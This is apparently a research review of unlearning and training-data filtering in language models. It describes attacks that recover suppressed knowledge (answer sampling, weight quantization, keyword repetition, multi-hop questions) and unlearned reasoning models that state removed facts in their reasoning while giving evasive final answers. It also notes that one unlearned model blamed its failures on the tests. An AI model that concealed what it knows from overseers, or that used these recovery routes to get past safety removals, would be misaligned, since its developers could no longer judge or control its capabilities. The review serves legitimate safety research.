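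A minimal set is not always the smallest possible one. Suppose the model also knows that Xavier's child is Wyatt, and a third rule lets it deduce from this that Wyatt's father is Xavier. A developer who deletes fact 2 must now delete the new fact too. The minimal sets that include fact 2 grow to four facts, counting the target, while those that include fact 1 stay at three.

Real families have many more such connections. Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and wrote 48 rules for the relationships. In this dataset, deeply unlearning one relationship can require removing more than ten facts. For more than half of the facts, their search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove.

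They fine-tuned four models on the dataset, the largest of them Llama 3 8B, until the models had memorised it. They then unlearned 55 relationships, one at a time, with gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods. One of these, the task vector, overtrains a copy of the model on the target and subtracts the resulting change in weights. The other, called Who's Harry Potter, uses an overtrained copy to lower the probability of the words that the copy favours. Wu and colleagues measured success by recall:

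$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Here $U^*$ ranges over the minimal sets, and recall is the share removed from the minimal set that the method came closest to removing completely. The second measure, accuracy, is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows.

No method reached 80% on both recall and accuracy. Among the runs with at least 80% recall, the best average accuracy was 77%, for gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B. The model therefore lost about 160 of its 700 facts in forgetting a single relationship. Most of the damage was to facts close to the target. On the two larger models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. Removing the target alone caused little loss, so the damage came from trying to remove the facts from which it could be deduced.

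Under the definition, a method with 80% recall still fails, because the target can be deduced from the facts that remain. In the example, removing the target and fact 1 removes two of the three facts in a minimal set, for a recall of 67%, but the target can still be deduced from facts 3 and 4. The same is true of any recall below 100%, because a removal that blocked every derivation would contain a complete minimal set. Finding the best minimal set is computationally hard, so Wu and colleagues searched a sample of minimal sets, and the true recall may be somewhat higher than they report.

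The score can also overstate a model's ability to recover removed facts. It measures what follows logically from the facts a model still reports, but Wu and colleagues did not ask the models to make the deduction. A small model might know facts 3 and 4 without ever combining them. On the other hand, supporting facts that the model no longer reports may only be suppressed, and fine-tuning could bring them back.

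Three of the four methods did better on the two larger models, where they kept roughly ten points more accuracy at high recall. Wu and colleagues suspect that larger models represent the connections between facts better, so that removing one fact also weakens related ones. If so, the connections that help a model deduce a removed fact may also help unlearning weaken the facts it could be deduced from.

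### Finding and cutting the support

Wu and colleagues had a complete list of facts and rules because they invented them. For an ordinary model, a developer first has to find out which facts and rules could be used to deduce the target. In September 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues proposed a method for this, called DUMIC, in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*.

DUMIC starts from the subject of the target fact and prompts the model for related people and things. A model's output doesn't include everything it associates with a name, so DUMIC also decodes names from the model's intermediate layers. It then prompts the model for how each new name relates to the previous one, and continues until a chain of facts reaches the target's object. A second language model checks whether each chain implies the target. DUMIC keeps only the chains in which the model is reasonably confident of every fact.

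In the last step, DUMIC chooses which facts to delete. In the family example, one chain runs from Camila through Xavier to Wyatt and the other runs through Nora. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 in fact 1, 0.9 in fact 2, 0.6 in fact 3 and 0.8 in fact 4. DUMIC finds the set of facts with the lowest total confidence whose deletion would break every chain. Here that set is facts 2 and 3, with a total of 1.5. DUMIC adds these facts to the target and passes them all to an ordinary unlearning method.

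Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on 100 facts about the characters in the Harry Potter novels, using two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. A chain scores 1 if the unlearned model gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise its score is the relative fall in the model's confidence in the weakest fact. These are the results for gradient ascent:

| Facts unlearned | Qwen3.5-27B: chain score | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4 31B: chain score | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers unchanged |
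|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.80 | 89% | 0.55 | 89% |
| Targets and all support found | 0.96 | 71% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Targets and DUMIC's selection | 0.93 | 75% | 0.69 | 91% |

Gemma's perfect score comes from a broken model, which also scored zero on a reasoning test. DUMIC's selection avoids that collapse, but on Qwen it still changes a quarter of the answers to questions about nearby facts.

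Unlearning only the targets broke most of the chains on Qwen, although Wang and colleagues describe ordinary unlearning as leaving the supporting knowledge intact. The result depends a good deal on how the training changes the weights. When they trained small adapters on Qwen instead of all its weights, unlearning only the targets scored between −0.64 and 0.11. A negative score means the model became more confident in the supporting facts.

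The method also worked less well on longer lists. Its average score on Qwen fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. This may be partly because the search misses more of the facts that support the additional targets. On Gemma it found 1,376 valid chains for the 100 targets, about half as many as Wang and colleagues found in a map of relationships built from the novels. A developer can't count on finding the rest, and one missed chain is enough to deduce a target. As with the family relationships, the score measures whether the model still knows the supporting facts, not whether it can deduce the target from them.

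### Questions that need several facts

Multi-hop questions come closer to testing how a model uses its facts. To name the continent where Oda Lindqvist, the invented mapmaker, was born, a model needs to know that she was born in Turku and that Turku is in Europe. The removed fact is one of these premises, so a model that has lost it should fail. In the family example, the removed fact was instead the conclusion, and the model kept the premises.

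Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, tested this with MQuAKE, a set of questions that need between two and four linked facts about the real world. They unlearned some of the single facts and then asked the questions that depended on them. Unlearning on its own ruined the models, so they combined it with training on a retain set. The percentages give the share of questions for which the model ranked the right answer first, before and after unlearning with NPO:

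| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Phi-3.5 Mini, before | Phi-3.5 Mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed facts, asked directly | 99.2% | 66.8% | 89.1% | 36.6% |
| Multi-hop, using a removed fact | 98.1% | 90.0% | 81.4% | 88.5% |
| Multi-hop, using only kept facts | 98.3% | 95.4% | 81.5% | 90.2% |

Llama could still answer direct questions about two thirds of the removed facts, so it is unsurprising that it could also answer many multi-hop questions. More surprisingly, Phi could answer only 37% of the direct questions but did nearly as well on multi-hop questions that used a removed fact as on those that didn't. Its multi-hop scores rose overall, probably because the extra training taught it more about this kind of question.

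If the model answered an indirect question by recalling the removed fact, then the fact was still in its weights and the question got around the suppression. But the model could have reached "Europe" in other ways. It might have worked out "Turku" from what it knows about Lindqvist's parents' bakery, which would be re-derivation. It might have stored separately that she was Finnish, a fact that nobody tried to remove. Or it might have guessed from her name.

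In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, a model reaches the right answer from a wrong intermediate fact. They asked which continent contains the country of origin of the French rugby team Castres Olympique. Before unlearning, the model named the United Kingdom as the country, which they count as a mistake, but still gave the right continent. Because there are so few continents, a model that names the wrong country will often still name the right continent.

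A better test would also ask for the intermediate fact and use questions where a wrong step leads to a wrong answer. It would give the same questions to a model that never learned the fact, to show how many answers come from guessing.

Choi and colleagues' remedy, MUNCH, filters the answers and leaves the weights unchanged. GPT-4o splits each question into single steps, and the original model answers them. MUNCH then checks the probability that the unlearned model assigns to each of those answers. If any probability is too low, the system declines to answer. For Llama unlearned with NPO, this cut the score on the affected multi-hop questions from 90.0% to 7.4%, and the score on the other multi-hop questions from 95.4% to 86.2%. But MUNCH needs the original model, which still contains all the removed knowledge, so it is unsuitable for an open-weight release.

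### Six ways of asking

In August 2026, Qian, Zhang and colleagues, in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, extended the multi-hop test to six kinds of question. (They are not the group behind layered unlearning.) Applied to Lindqvist's birthplace, the six could look like this:

| Kind of reasoning | Example |
|---|---|
| Chain of facts | In which country was Lindqvist born? |
| Rule and case | Anyone born in Finland's oldest city can join a certain club. Can Lindqvist? |
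| Second name | Where was the author of the 1934 Baltic atlas born? |
| Shared feature | What do Lindqvist and a composer from Turku have in common? |
| Elimination | Three cities claim Lindqvist as a native, and two of them, Bergen and Riga, are wrong. Which is the third? |
| Backward from a rule | Every member of a society was born outside Finland. Was Lindqvist a member? |

Unlearning affected the different types of reasoning questions very unevenly. The task vector method cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 64% on chains of facts but only by 28% on questions that reason backward from a rule. Gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors reduced accuracy on elimination questions by only 5% to 35% on the three models tested. Two newer methods, which target particular words, reduced it more but sometimes raised accuracy on questions that apply a rule. Earlier benchmarks had mostly used direct questions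 and chains of facts, so they may have made unlearning look more thorough than it was.

However, elimination questions may be a poor test of leakage. If a question names most of the candidates and rules them out, a model that never knew the answer has a good chance of answering correctly.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues then took the questions that each unlearned model got wrong and tried to recover the answers with three attacks: sampling several answers instead of taking the most probable one, storing the weights with fewer digits, and repeating key words in the prompt. None of these gives the model the missing fact. For Llama unlearned with gradient ascent, sampling recovered 42% of the single-hop answers and 56% of the multi-hop ones.

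For five of the six unlearning methods, the recovery rate was higher for multi-hop questions than for single-hop ones in 38 of 45 comparisons across the three models and three attacks. The exceptions included RMU on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where repeating key words recovered 36% of the single-hop answers and 23% of the multi-hop ones. For the sixth method, which shifts the model's attention away from important words, the single-hop rate was more often the higher one.

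Qian, Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that unlearning blocks direct recall but leaves the network of related facts in place. This is plausible and fits the evidence that fine-tuning revives unlearned facts. But many of the differences are only a few points, multi-hop answers may be easier to guess, and sampling gives the model several chances to guess correctly. Without a comparison to a model that never learned the facts, the experiment can't show how much of the recovery is lucky guessing.

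### Hints scattered across the training data

Data filtering removes documents that state a fact, but other documents may contain hints that together reveal it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can combine such hints during training. They call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence is spread across the training data and none of it is in the prompt.

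In their best-known experiment, they gave a city a code name and fine-tuned a model only on statements of its distance from other cities. Each distance places the unknown city on a circle, and a few circles are enough to fix its position. No statement names the city, so a filter searching for "Paris" would have removed nothing. Yet the fine-tuned model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without worked examples in the prompt or written-out reasoning.

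Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs from an unnamed function could sometimes define the function and compute its inverse.

The ability was unreliable. GPT-4 did better than the smaller GPT-3.5, and both did worse as the hidden structure became more complex. Larger models may therefore recover more from the hints that a filter leaves behind, although a difference between two models is weak evidence for a trend.

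The city experiment is also easier than recovering a filtered subject. The model already knew where Paris was, what people eat there and how far it is from Madrid. It only had to learn that an unfamiliar code name referred to a familiar place. A model trained on data without any mention of Paris could use the distances to locate a point on the map, but it would have no name or description for that point.

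*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) supports this reading. It found that, in many cases, this kind of fine-tuning had much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, which pushed the model towards a general concept. Training such a vector from scratch produced the same ability. In those cases, the fine-tuning seems to select something the model already represents rather than build new knowledge, so a well-filtered model would have much less to select from.

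A model can also use facts from training to explain new evidence, which is known as abduction. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on the names of invented chatbots and descriptions of their behavior, but not on any conversations with them. When shown characteristic replies in a prompt, the model could use the descriptions from training to correctly name at least one of the chatbots. If a filter removed particular cases but kept the general descriptions, a user with one clue might get the model to supply the rest.

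### Reasoning that reveals what the answer hides

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they give a final answer. This gives them more room to combine facts, and removed knowledge can appear in the chain of thought as well as in the answer. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two open-weight reasoning models from DeepSeek and tested them on WMDP. The final answers suggested that the models had forgotten the subject, as both scored about 31%, compared with 62% and 76% before.

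Another language model, o3-mini, then graded the written reasoning. The reasoning counted as a leak if it added relevant facts, correctly ruled out an option, or pointed towards the right answer. After unlearning, the 8-billion-parameter model still leaked on 19.7% of the questions, down from 72.5%, and the 14-billion-parameter model on 31.2%, down from 86.5%.

Some of these leaks may be guesses. A model that reasons aloud about four options will sometimes argue for the right one by chance, and grading does not show whether it guessed. Measuring how often this happens would require a comparison with a model that never learned the subject.

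R-TOFU, a 2025 benchmark about invented authors, provides clearer evidence. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) reports that standard unlearning methods can leave a model that states the removed facts in its reasoning, then gives an evasive final answer. In one example, the reasoning includes the title of a book by an author the model was supposed to have forgotten. Nobody can deduce a book's title from the author's name, so the title must still have been in the weights.

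Preventing the model from thinking is hard. When Wang, Fan and colleagues forced the RMU model to start with an empty reasoning section, leaks on the smaller model fell only from 19.7% to 18.9%. Penalising words such as "wait" and "but", which often link the steps of a chain of thought, helped even less.

Their own method, R²MU, extends RMU to the reasoning itself. They split the forget text into pieces, have the model reason about each piece, and train the activations for that reasoning towards the same kind of random vector that RMU uses. A further term keeps the activations for worked mathematics problems close to those of the original model. These are the results for the smaller model:

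| Treatment | Reasoning that leaks | Final answers correct | Average on three reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 61.8% | 52.7% |
| RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% |
| R²MU without the mathematics term | 1.0% | 32.4% | 0.0% |
| R²MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 52.6% |

R²MU almost eliminates the leaks and keeps the model's ability in mathematics and science. But the test doesn't show what the model writes in place of the leaked reasoning. When Maccoby and Wang tried R²MU on the invented authors, at least 95% of the model's responses to questions about the removed authors were incoherent. The model often repeated fragments and never reached an answer. Such text contains no removed facts, but it is little evidence of whether the facts are still in the weights.

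In *GUARD*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced similar failures to the training objectives. Gradient ascent moved probability from the removed words to other plausible words rather than to expressions of ignorance, so the model invented facts. Training the model to refuse changed the final answer more than the reasoning before it. With R²MU, the disturbance spread to the point where the model should stop reasoning and begin its answer. None of these objectives gives the model a sensible way to continue once it has lost the fact.

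GUARD uses a language model to rewrite the reasoning that leaked, keeping its style but changing it so that it expresses uncertainty and then ends in a refusal. Yan and colleagues first train a short sequence of artificial tokens that steers the unchanged model towards this rewritten reasoning. They then train the model to behave the same way without those tokens.

Maccoby and Wang's method, REDaCT, does not change the model's weights. Instead, a small classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning as the model produces it. At the first leak, the system discards the rest, inserts a trained vector and has the model continue from there. In their tests, every final answer to questions about authors whose facts had been removed was a coherent refusal, and the model's general ability hardly changed. On new questions that each combined several removed facts, there were no leaks in the final answers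 and few in the reasoning.

GUARD and REDaCT both hide what a model knows. GUARD trains the model to respond as though it didn't know, and REDaCT deletes what the model was about to reveal. That may be enough for a company that hosts its own model, but anyone can run an open-weight model without REDaCT's checks. Fine-tuning might undo changes to the weights, such as those R²MU makes, and Wang, Fan and colleagues did not test for that.

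### From family trees to a technical field

The rules in the family experiment are short and exact, and the tester knows them all. No such list exists for biology or engineering, where many rules hold only under certain conditions and many steps need a measured quantity. Even family rules are hard to write correctly. As printed in Wu and colleagues' paper, two of the ten rules for "child" would also count a child's spouse as a child.

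Deep unlearning would probably remove wanted knowledge in technical fields too. Removing the facts that supported one family relationship also removed many other relationships. In a technical field, many of the supporting facts are ordinary textbook knowledge that a developer wants to keep, and each general principle supports many different conclusions. RMU doesn't look for supporting facts, yet it still lowered performance in school and college virology, which suggests that this would quickly become a problem.

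It is much less clear how often a capable model could work out removed technical knowledge. Most questions in these tests need two or three facts, and a longer derivation has more steps that can go wrong. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and never checks its work, it correctly completes a two-step deduction in 81% of cases and a ten-step one in 35%. A model that can check its intermediate results would do better, perhaps much better.

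Checking whether a removed fact can be deduced from the facts that were kept helps only where reasoning can supply the missing step. A model might work out from other family relationships that Camila is Wyatt's mother, but it can't deduce the house number of the Lindqvists' bakery. Technical procedures usually involve both facts that follow from general principles and details that somebody had to find by experiment. Tests on invented families contain many deducible facts because they use relationships chosen to follow from one another. They don't measure how much of a real procedure consists of experimental details, which a model would still lack after a successful removal.

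## Reinventing removed methods by reasoning

A model can deduce a family relationship from two or three other facts, but to recover a removed method it usually also needs at least one new idea and has to make every part fit together. Zhao, Luo and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models can do this in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They made models unlearn a textbook algorithm and then gave them a programming problem that needs it. Algorithms suit this test because they are harmless and a computer can check a proposed one in seconds. In 2025, Robert Yang had suggested using unlearning this way, but only as a concept.

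### Forgetting one algorithm at a time

Zhao and colleagues chose 20 algorithms and three open-weight models. Two are 4-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, called Thinking and Instruct, of which only Thinking reasons at length before it answers. The third is Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters. Each model unlearned each algorithm separately, which produced 60 unlearned models.

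To make the model unlearn the algorithm, the researchers first fine-tuned it on about 3,000 replies that professed ignorance of the algorithm. To get replies in the model's own style, they asked the original model about algorithms with made-up names, then replaced those names with the real one in its answers. Next, they used reinforcement learning, having the model answer a few dozen questions about the algorithm many times. An answer earned a reward only if another language model judged it readable and found nothing in it about the algorithm. On new questions, the unlearned models revealed nothing about the algorithm in 90% to 96% of their answers on average.

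Each model then attempted the programming problem, which had a speed requirement that ruled out the obvious slower solutions. The model could run code and had up to 20 rounds to write a program that passed the tests. After each failed submission, the same unlearned model, prompted as a checker, explained what was wrong without giving the solution. Each model had 128 trials with no hint, 128 with a general hint about the approach, and 128 with a full step-by-step description. The researchers also read every program that passed, to catch any that had passed by luck.

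### Two attempts at Dijkstra's algorithm

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route from one place to every other. The sample in the task represents five towns and six one-way roads: A to B is 10 km, A to C is 5, C to B is 2, B to D is 1, C to E is 9 and E to D is 4. Starting from A, the nearest town is C, at 5 km. Every other road out of A is longer, so no detour to C can be shorter, and the algorithm settles C, meaning its distance is final. Through C, B is 7 km from A and E is 14. B is now the nearest unsettled town, and through B, D is 8 km from A. The algorithm repeats this until it has settled every town.

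With $N$ towns and $M$ roads, this takes about $N^2 + M$ steps. An older method, Bellman–Ford, goes through the whole list of roads up to $N-1$ times. For 1,000 towns with roads between all of them, Bellman–Ford takes about a billion steps instead of two million, so it fails the time limit.

In one successful run without hints, the Thinking model started with slower methods it still knew and wrote that it was giving up. It submitted a program that treated all roads as equally long, then one that used Bellman–Ford, and received feedback that Bellman–Ford was too slow. In the fourth round, it passed with a program that scans for the nearest unsettled town.

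The model may have remembered Dijkstra's algorithm rather than reinvented it. Just before the final program, it wrote that the required speed was possible "if we don't use a heap". The usual textbook version of the algorithm uses this data structure, so the remark suggests a memory of that version. It isn't proof, because the problem statement also listed a heap among the available tools.

A failed run is just as hard to interpret. In the tenth round, the model considered handling the towns in order of their current distance, which is the central idea of the removed algorithm. It rejected this as part of the closely related Prim's algorithm, and was still submitting Bellman–Ford in the twentieth round.

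The unlearning may have caused that dismissal. During training, an answer received no reward if it stated the algorithm's core steps, even as a fresh derivation. For Dijkstra's algorithm, an answer also received no reward if it said that a heap could solve shortest-path problems. Training therefore discouraged the reasoning that the test required. The researchers kept programming tasks out of the unlearning data to limit such damage, but that doesn't rule it out.

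### What the models recovered

The figures below are average success rates over the 20 algorithms.

| Model | Original, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, general hint | Unlearned, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any of the three models. Zhao and colleagues compared this with difficulty ratings from a competitive-programming site. Of the 12 easier algorithms, 11 were recovered by at least one model. No model recovered any of the 6 harder ones or the 2 that have no rating.

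The ratings reflect how hard the program is to write as well as how hard the idea is, which matters for the one easy algorithm that no unlearned model recovered. Moore's majority vote finds which candidate has more than half the votes in a long list while storing only one name and one count. It adds one to the count when the next vote matches the name, subtracts one when it doesn't, and takes a new name when the count reaches zero. The algorithm fits in a few lines of code, but all 384 trials without hints failed.

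Gemma found a different method, which picked 64 votes by a scrambled rule and checked whether any of the names on them had a majority. This would nearly always work in practice, and it passed the automatic tests. The researchers rejected it because the task required a guarantee for every possible list, and someone who knew the rule could construct a list that defeats it. That standard is fair for judging whether a model has reinvented an algorithm, but a person trying to misuse a model would only need a method that works in practice.

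"No hint" is also slightly misleading, because the problem statement reveals that a solution exists and how fast it should be. Strassen's algorithm multiplies matrices by splitting each into four blocks, and it uses seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. The task specifies a running time of $n^{\log_2 7}$, which nearly reveals that the solution uses seven multiplications. An attacker would often also know that something can be done, so the test is more realistic for removed knowledge than for original discovery.

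Feedback helped the models succeed more often but didn't increase the number of algorithms they recovered. The Thinking model succeeded in 20.5% of trials when it was told only whether its program had passed, 30.1% with its own explanations, and 36.6% with explanations from a stronger model. It recovered ten algorithms in all three cases. Without explanations, its answers grew shorter from round to round and sometimes attributed failures to the tests.

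All ten had already appeared in the first round of some trial, so the later rounds mostly repaired details. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more fresh starts would help more than longer revision. If so, 128 trials may be too few. A model that finds a method once in a thousand attempts would fail in all 128 trials about 88% of the time, and anyone who can check programs automatically can feasibly run a thousand attempts.

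### Leftover memory and damage

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on what the models could invent, since some knowledge may have survived the unlearning. Their own figures support the idea that some did. Unlearning was least effective for Dijkstra's algorithm in each model: the Thinking model still revealed some knowledge of it in 28% of its answers about it, and Gemma did so in 26%.

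Prim's algorithm, which links all the towns with the least total length of road by repeatedly adding the town that needs the shortest new road, is built almost exactly like Dijkstra's and has the same difficulty rating. Each model that had unlearned one of the two kept the other. Yet the Thinking model recovered Dijkstra's in 55.5% of trials and Prim's in none, and Gemma recovered Dijkstra's in 88.3% and Prim's in 3.1%. Both models had forgotten Prim's more thoroughly than Dijkstra's, so leftover memory can explain a gap this large, while reasoning ability hardly can.

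The pattern extends to the other algorithms. After unlearning, the Thinking model showed no knowledge of ten of them, and it reinvented three of those ten. It still showed a little knowledge of the other ten, and it reinvented seven. Difficulty may explain some of this difference, because harder algorithms could be both easier to erase and harder to reinvent.

But the rate is only an upper bound if unlearning left the models' other abilities alone, and it didn't. Here are six of the Thinking model's failures:

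| Algorithm | Original, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, step-by-step hint | Original, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's majority vote | 96.1% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Prim (cheapest network) | 99.2% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Inverse Burrows–Wheeler (unscrambles text) | 76.6% | 0% | 100% | 96.1% |
| Manacher (longest palindrome) | 94.5% | 0% | 31.2% | 99.2% |
| Hierholzer (route over every road once) | 42.2% | 0% | 4.7% | 50.0% |
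| Strassen (matrix multiplication) | 0% | 0% | 25.0% | 38.3% |

The first three are the most informative. The model could carry out the method once it had the description, so it lacked either the idea or the readiness to pursue it. With Manacher's and Hierholzer's algorithms, the unlearned model usually failed even with the full recipe, while the original did much better. Unlearning had impaired more than its memory of these two algorithms, so a score of zero without hints is little evidence of whether it could have re-derived them. The original model could not manage Strassen's algorithm either.

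Damage to general ability varied considerably. Gemma averaged 82.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems before unlearning and 68.0% afterwards, but the copy that had unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform scored 45.6%. The researchers trained each model on each algorithm only once, so how much these figures would vary between runs is unknown.

Leftover memory of a method makes it easier to rebuild, while damage from unlearning makes it harder, and the experiment can't show which effect was larger. It shows that small models often fail to rebuild a method after this kind of unlearning, but it doesn't establish a limit on what they could work out from the knowledge they kept.

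### Blocking only the name

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the weights alone and merely prevented the models from writing the algorithm's name. They set the probability of the tokens that begin the name to zero. This took several passes, because a model that couldn't write "Dijkstra" wrote "Dijsktra" or "DJikstra" instead. They added two larger models, and none of the four got any hints:

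| Model | Success rate, no restriction | Success rate, names blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 80.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.8% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.6% | 77.8% |

The block also covered some ordinary words and letters, but this explains only part of the drop, since scores on general coding and mathematics tests fell by just 3.7 and 6.0 points. Writing the name apparently helps a model retrieve the method. Gemma 12B's score on Pollard's rho, an algorithm for factoring numbers, fell from 88.3% to zero.

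That result complicates the main experiment. Gemma failed in all 128 trials even though its weights still held all its knowledge of Pollard's rho. So when an unlearned model fails to recover an algorithm, the knowledge may still be in its weights but require a cue, such as the algorithm's name, to retrieve.

The two larger models solved problems for all 20 algorithms with the names blocked, each in at least a fifth of trials. Neither model had unlearned anything, so the result shows better retrieval without the name and perhaps better reasoning. It is also the study's only evidence from models above 12 billion parameters, and frontier systems are far more capable than any model it tested. Zhao and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which combine language models with automated search over programs and have beaten the best known human-designed algorithms on selected tasks.

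As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a re-derivation test on a model whose training data was filtered, or on a closed frontier model from this year. The lack of tests on filtered models matters more for judging removal. Each model in this study lost one algorithm and kept the rest of computer science, whereas a filter for hazardous biology removes much of the surrounding subject. A filtered model would have no leftover memory of the removed material and no damage from unlearning, but it would also have fewer related methods to reason from.

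### Models whose knowledge stops at a date

Another way to avoid leftover memory is to train a model only on text written before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. The cutoff date works as a very broad data filter. Telling a modern model to ignore later events doesn't work. In an example from *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026), leading models asked about Twitter as of May 2015 bring up Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of the company. The paper also reports that larger models are no better at leaving out later events.

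Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It is among the largest models of its kind, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Its developers propose testing it on later inventions, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. They report no results for any of these.

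They did test programming. They showed models trained on the old text some short Python programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than equivalent ones trained on web pages, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. For instance, a model was given a function that shifts each letter five places forward, and it wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The examples were in the prompt, so this is closer to learning from context than to reinvention.

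Language models trained on old texts score so low on science questions that their failure to rediscover relativity would mean little. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared several of these models on hard school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%. Their own model, with 7.24 billion parameters, scored 27.9%, and another, talkie, scored 35.6%. A modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 51.6%. Some of the gap comes from questions that assume modern knowledge, and some from poor scans of old books.

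A successful rediscovery might also mean little, because later text is hard to keep out of the training data. Old books carry modern introductions and footnotes, and archives misdate some documents. An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War. GPT-1900 is a smaller model whose developer trains it on old physics texts and then on making discoveries. The training data for its standard version includes some text from after 1900. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a stricter version built to avoid this. None of these projects seems to have produced a well-controlled rediscovery so far.

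An easier approach is to compare how an ordinary model does on research published before and after its training data ends. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on research problems drawn from 30 papers, and the agents did worse on problems from papers published after their training data ended. Like the name-blocking result, this suggests that some of models' apparent reasoning comes from memory. But the set of papers is small, the later ones may simply be harder, and some of the training cutoffs are estimates.

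Even with a clean cutoff, a tester has to distinguish leaked knowledge from an idea the model worked out itself. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) counts a response as leaked only if it contains the exact name of something released after the cutoff, and the model couldn't have made up that name. This rule makes sense because nobody can deduce the name someone else will give an invention. But it would still miss a method that the model remembers and describes without naming, as the Thinking model did with Dijkstra's algorithm when it couldn't write "Dijkstra".

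### What reasoning can't supply

General relativity is about the most favourable example of discovery by thought alone. *Universal Velocity and Universal Force* (2010), an essay on relativity, argues that someone in the 1860s could have reached special relativity this way. It concedes, however, that discoveries are "seldom driven" this way, and names general relativity as the only exception.

Even with general relativity, reasoning alone didn't show that the theory was right. Einstein's theory predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, and a calculation from Newton's theory gives half that. Both figures follow correctly from their premises, so astronomers had to measure the bending during an eclipse in 1919. *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019) credits those observations with convincing the world that Einstein was right.

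A model that proposes new theories has the same problem. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), discoveries often come from plausible guesses rather than strict deduction, and the range of ideas where a model might find them also includes false ones. When the guesses are algorithms, a computer can easily sort the good from the bad. In every trial of the experiment on algorithms, including those without explanations, the model received a result showing whether its program had passed.

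Much practical knowledge has no such test. Suppose a potter wants a glaze that won't crack on a particular clay. A model that never saw a text on glazes might work out from general chemistry that the glaze and the clay should shrink by similar amounts as they cool. It can't work out how much this batch of clay shrinks, because that depends on where the clay came from and what is in it. Somebody has to fire a piece and measure it, and each firing takes about a day.

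Reasoning can still save much of that work. If the recipe has four settings with five plausible values each, there are 625 combinations to try. If a model narrows each setting to two values, only 16 remain. The potter still has to find the recipe by trial, but this now takes a few weeks instead of nearly two years. How much a model could help with a removed technical subject depends on how far general principles narrow the choices and how much time or money each trial takes. Tests on algorithms don't measure either of these.

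## What developers report, and the dispute over relying on removal

Most of the experiments used models far smaller than the ones people use every day. The companies that build the largest models could test removal on them, but they publish little about what they remove or how well it works. Stella Biderman, who heads the non-profit lab EleutherAI and helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, said companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it" (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). She attributes the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

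### Why Anthropic prefers classifiers

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company doesn't rely on filtering training data to keep models from learning about chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that if a model never learned the subject, nobody could extract it by jailbreaking the model or stealing its weights. But when Anthropic removed only text directly about such weapons, the model's abilities in the area fell only a little. Broader filtering had mixed results, and Wei thought making it work would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists.

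He also expected tools to make filtering even less effective, since a model that can do its own research depends less on what it learned in training. Anthropic had tried to filter for this too, he wrote, but didn't get enough assurance. The company relies instead on Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check users' prompts and the main model's answers. Its staff can update these when someone finds a new jailbreak, whereas changing a pretraining filter means training the model again.

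Wei made an exception for material whose removal would disrupt little legitimate use, such as research papers on AI control, the study of how to oversee models that may not be trustworthy.

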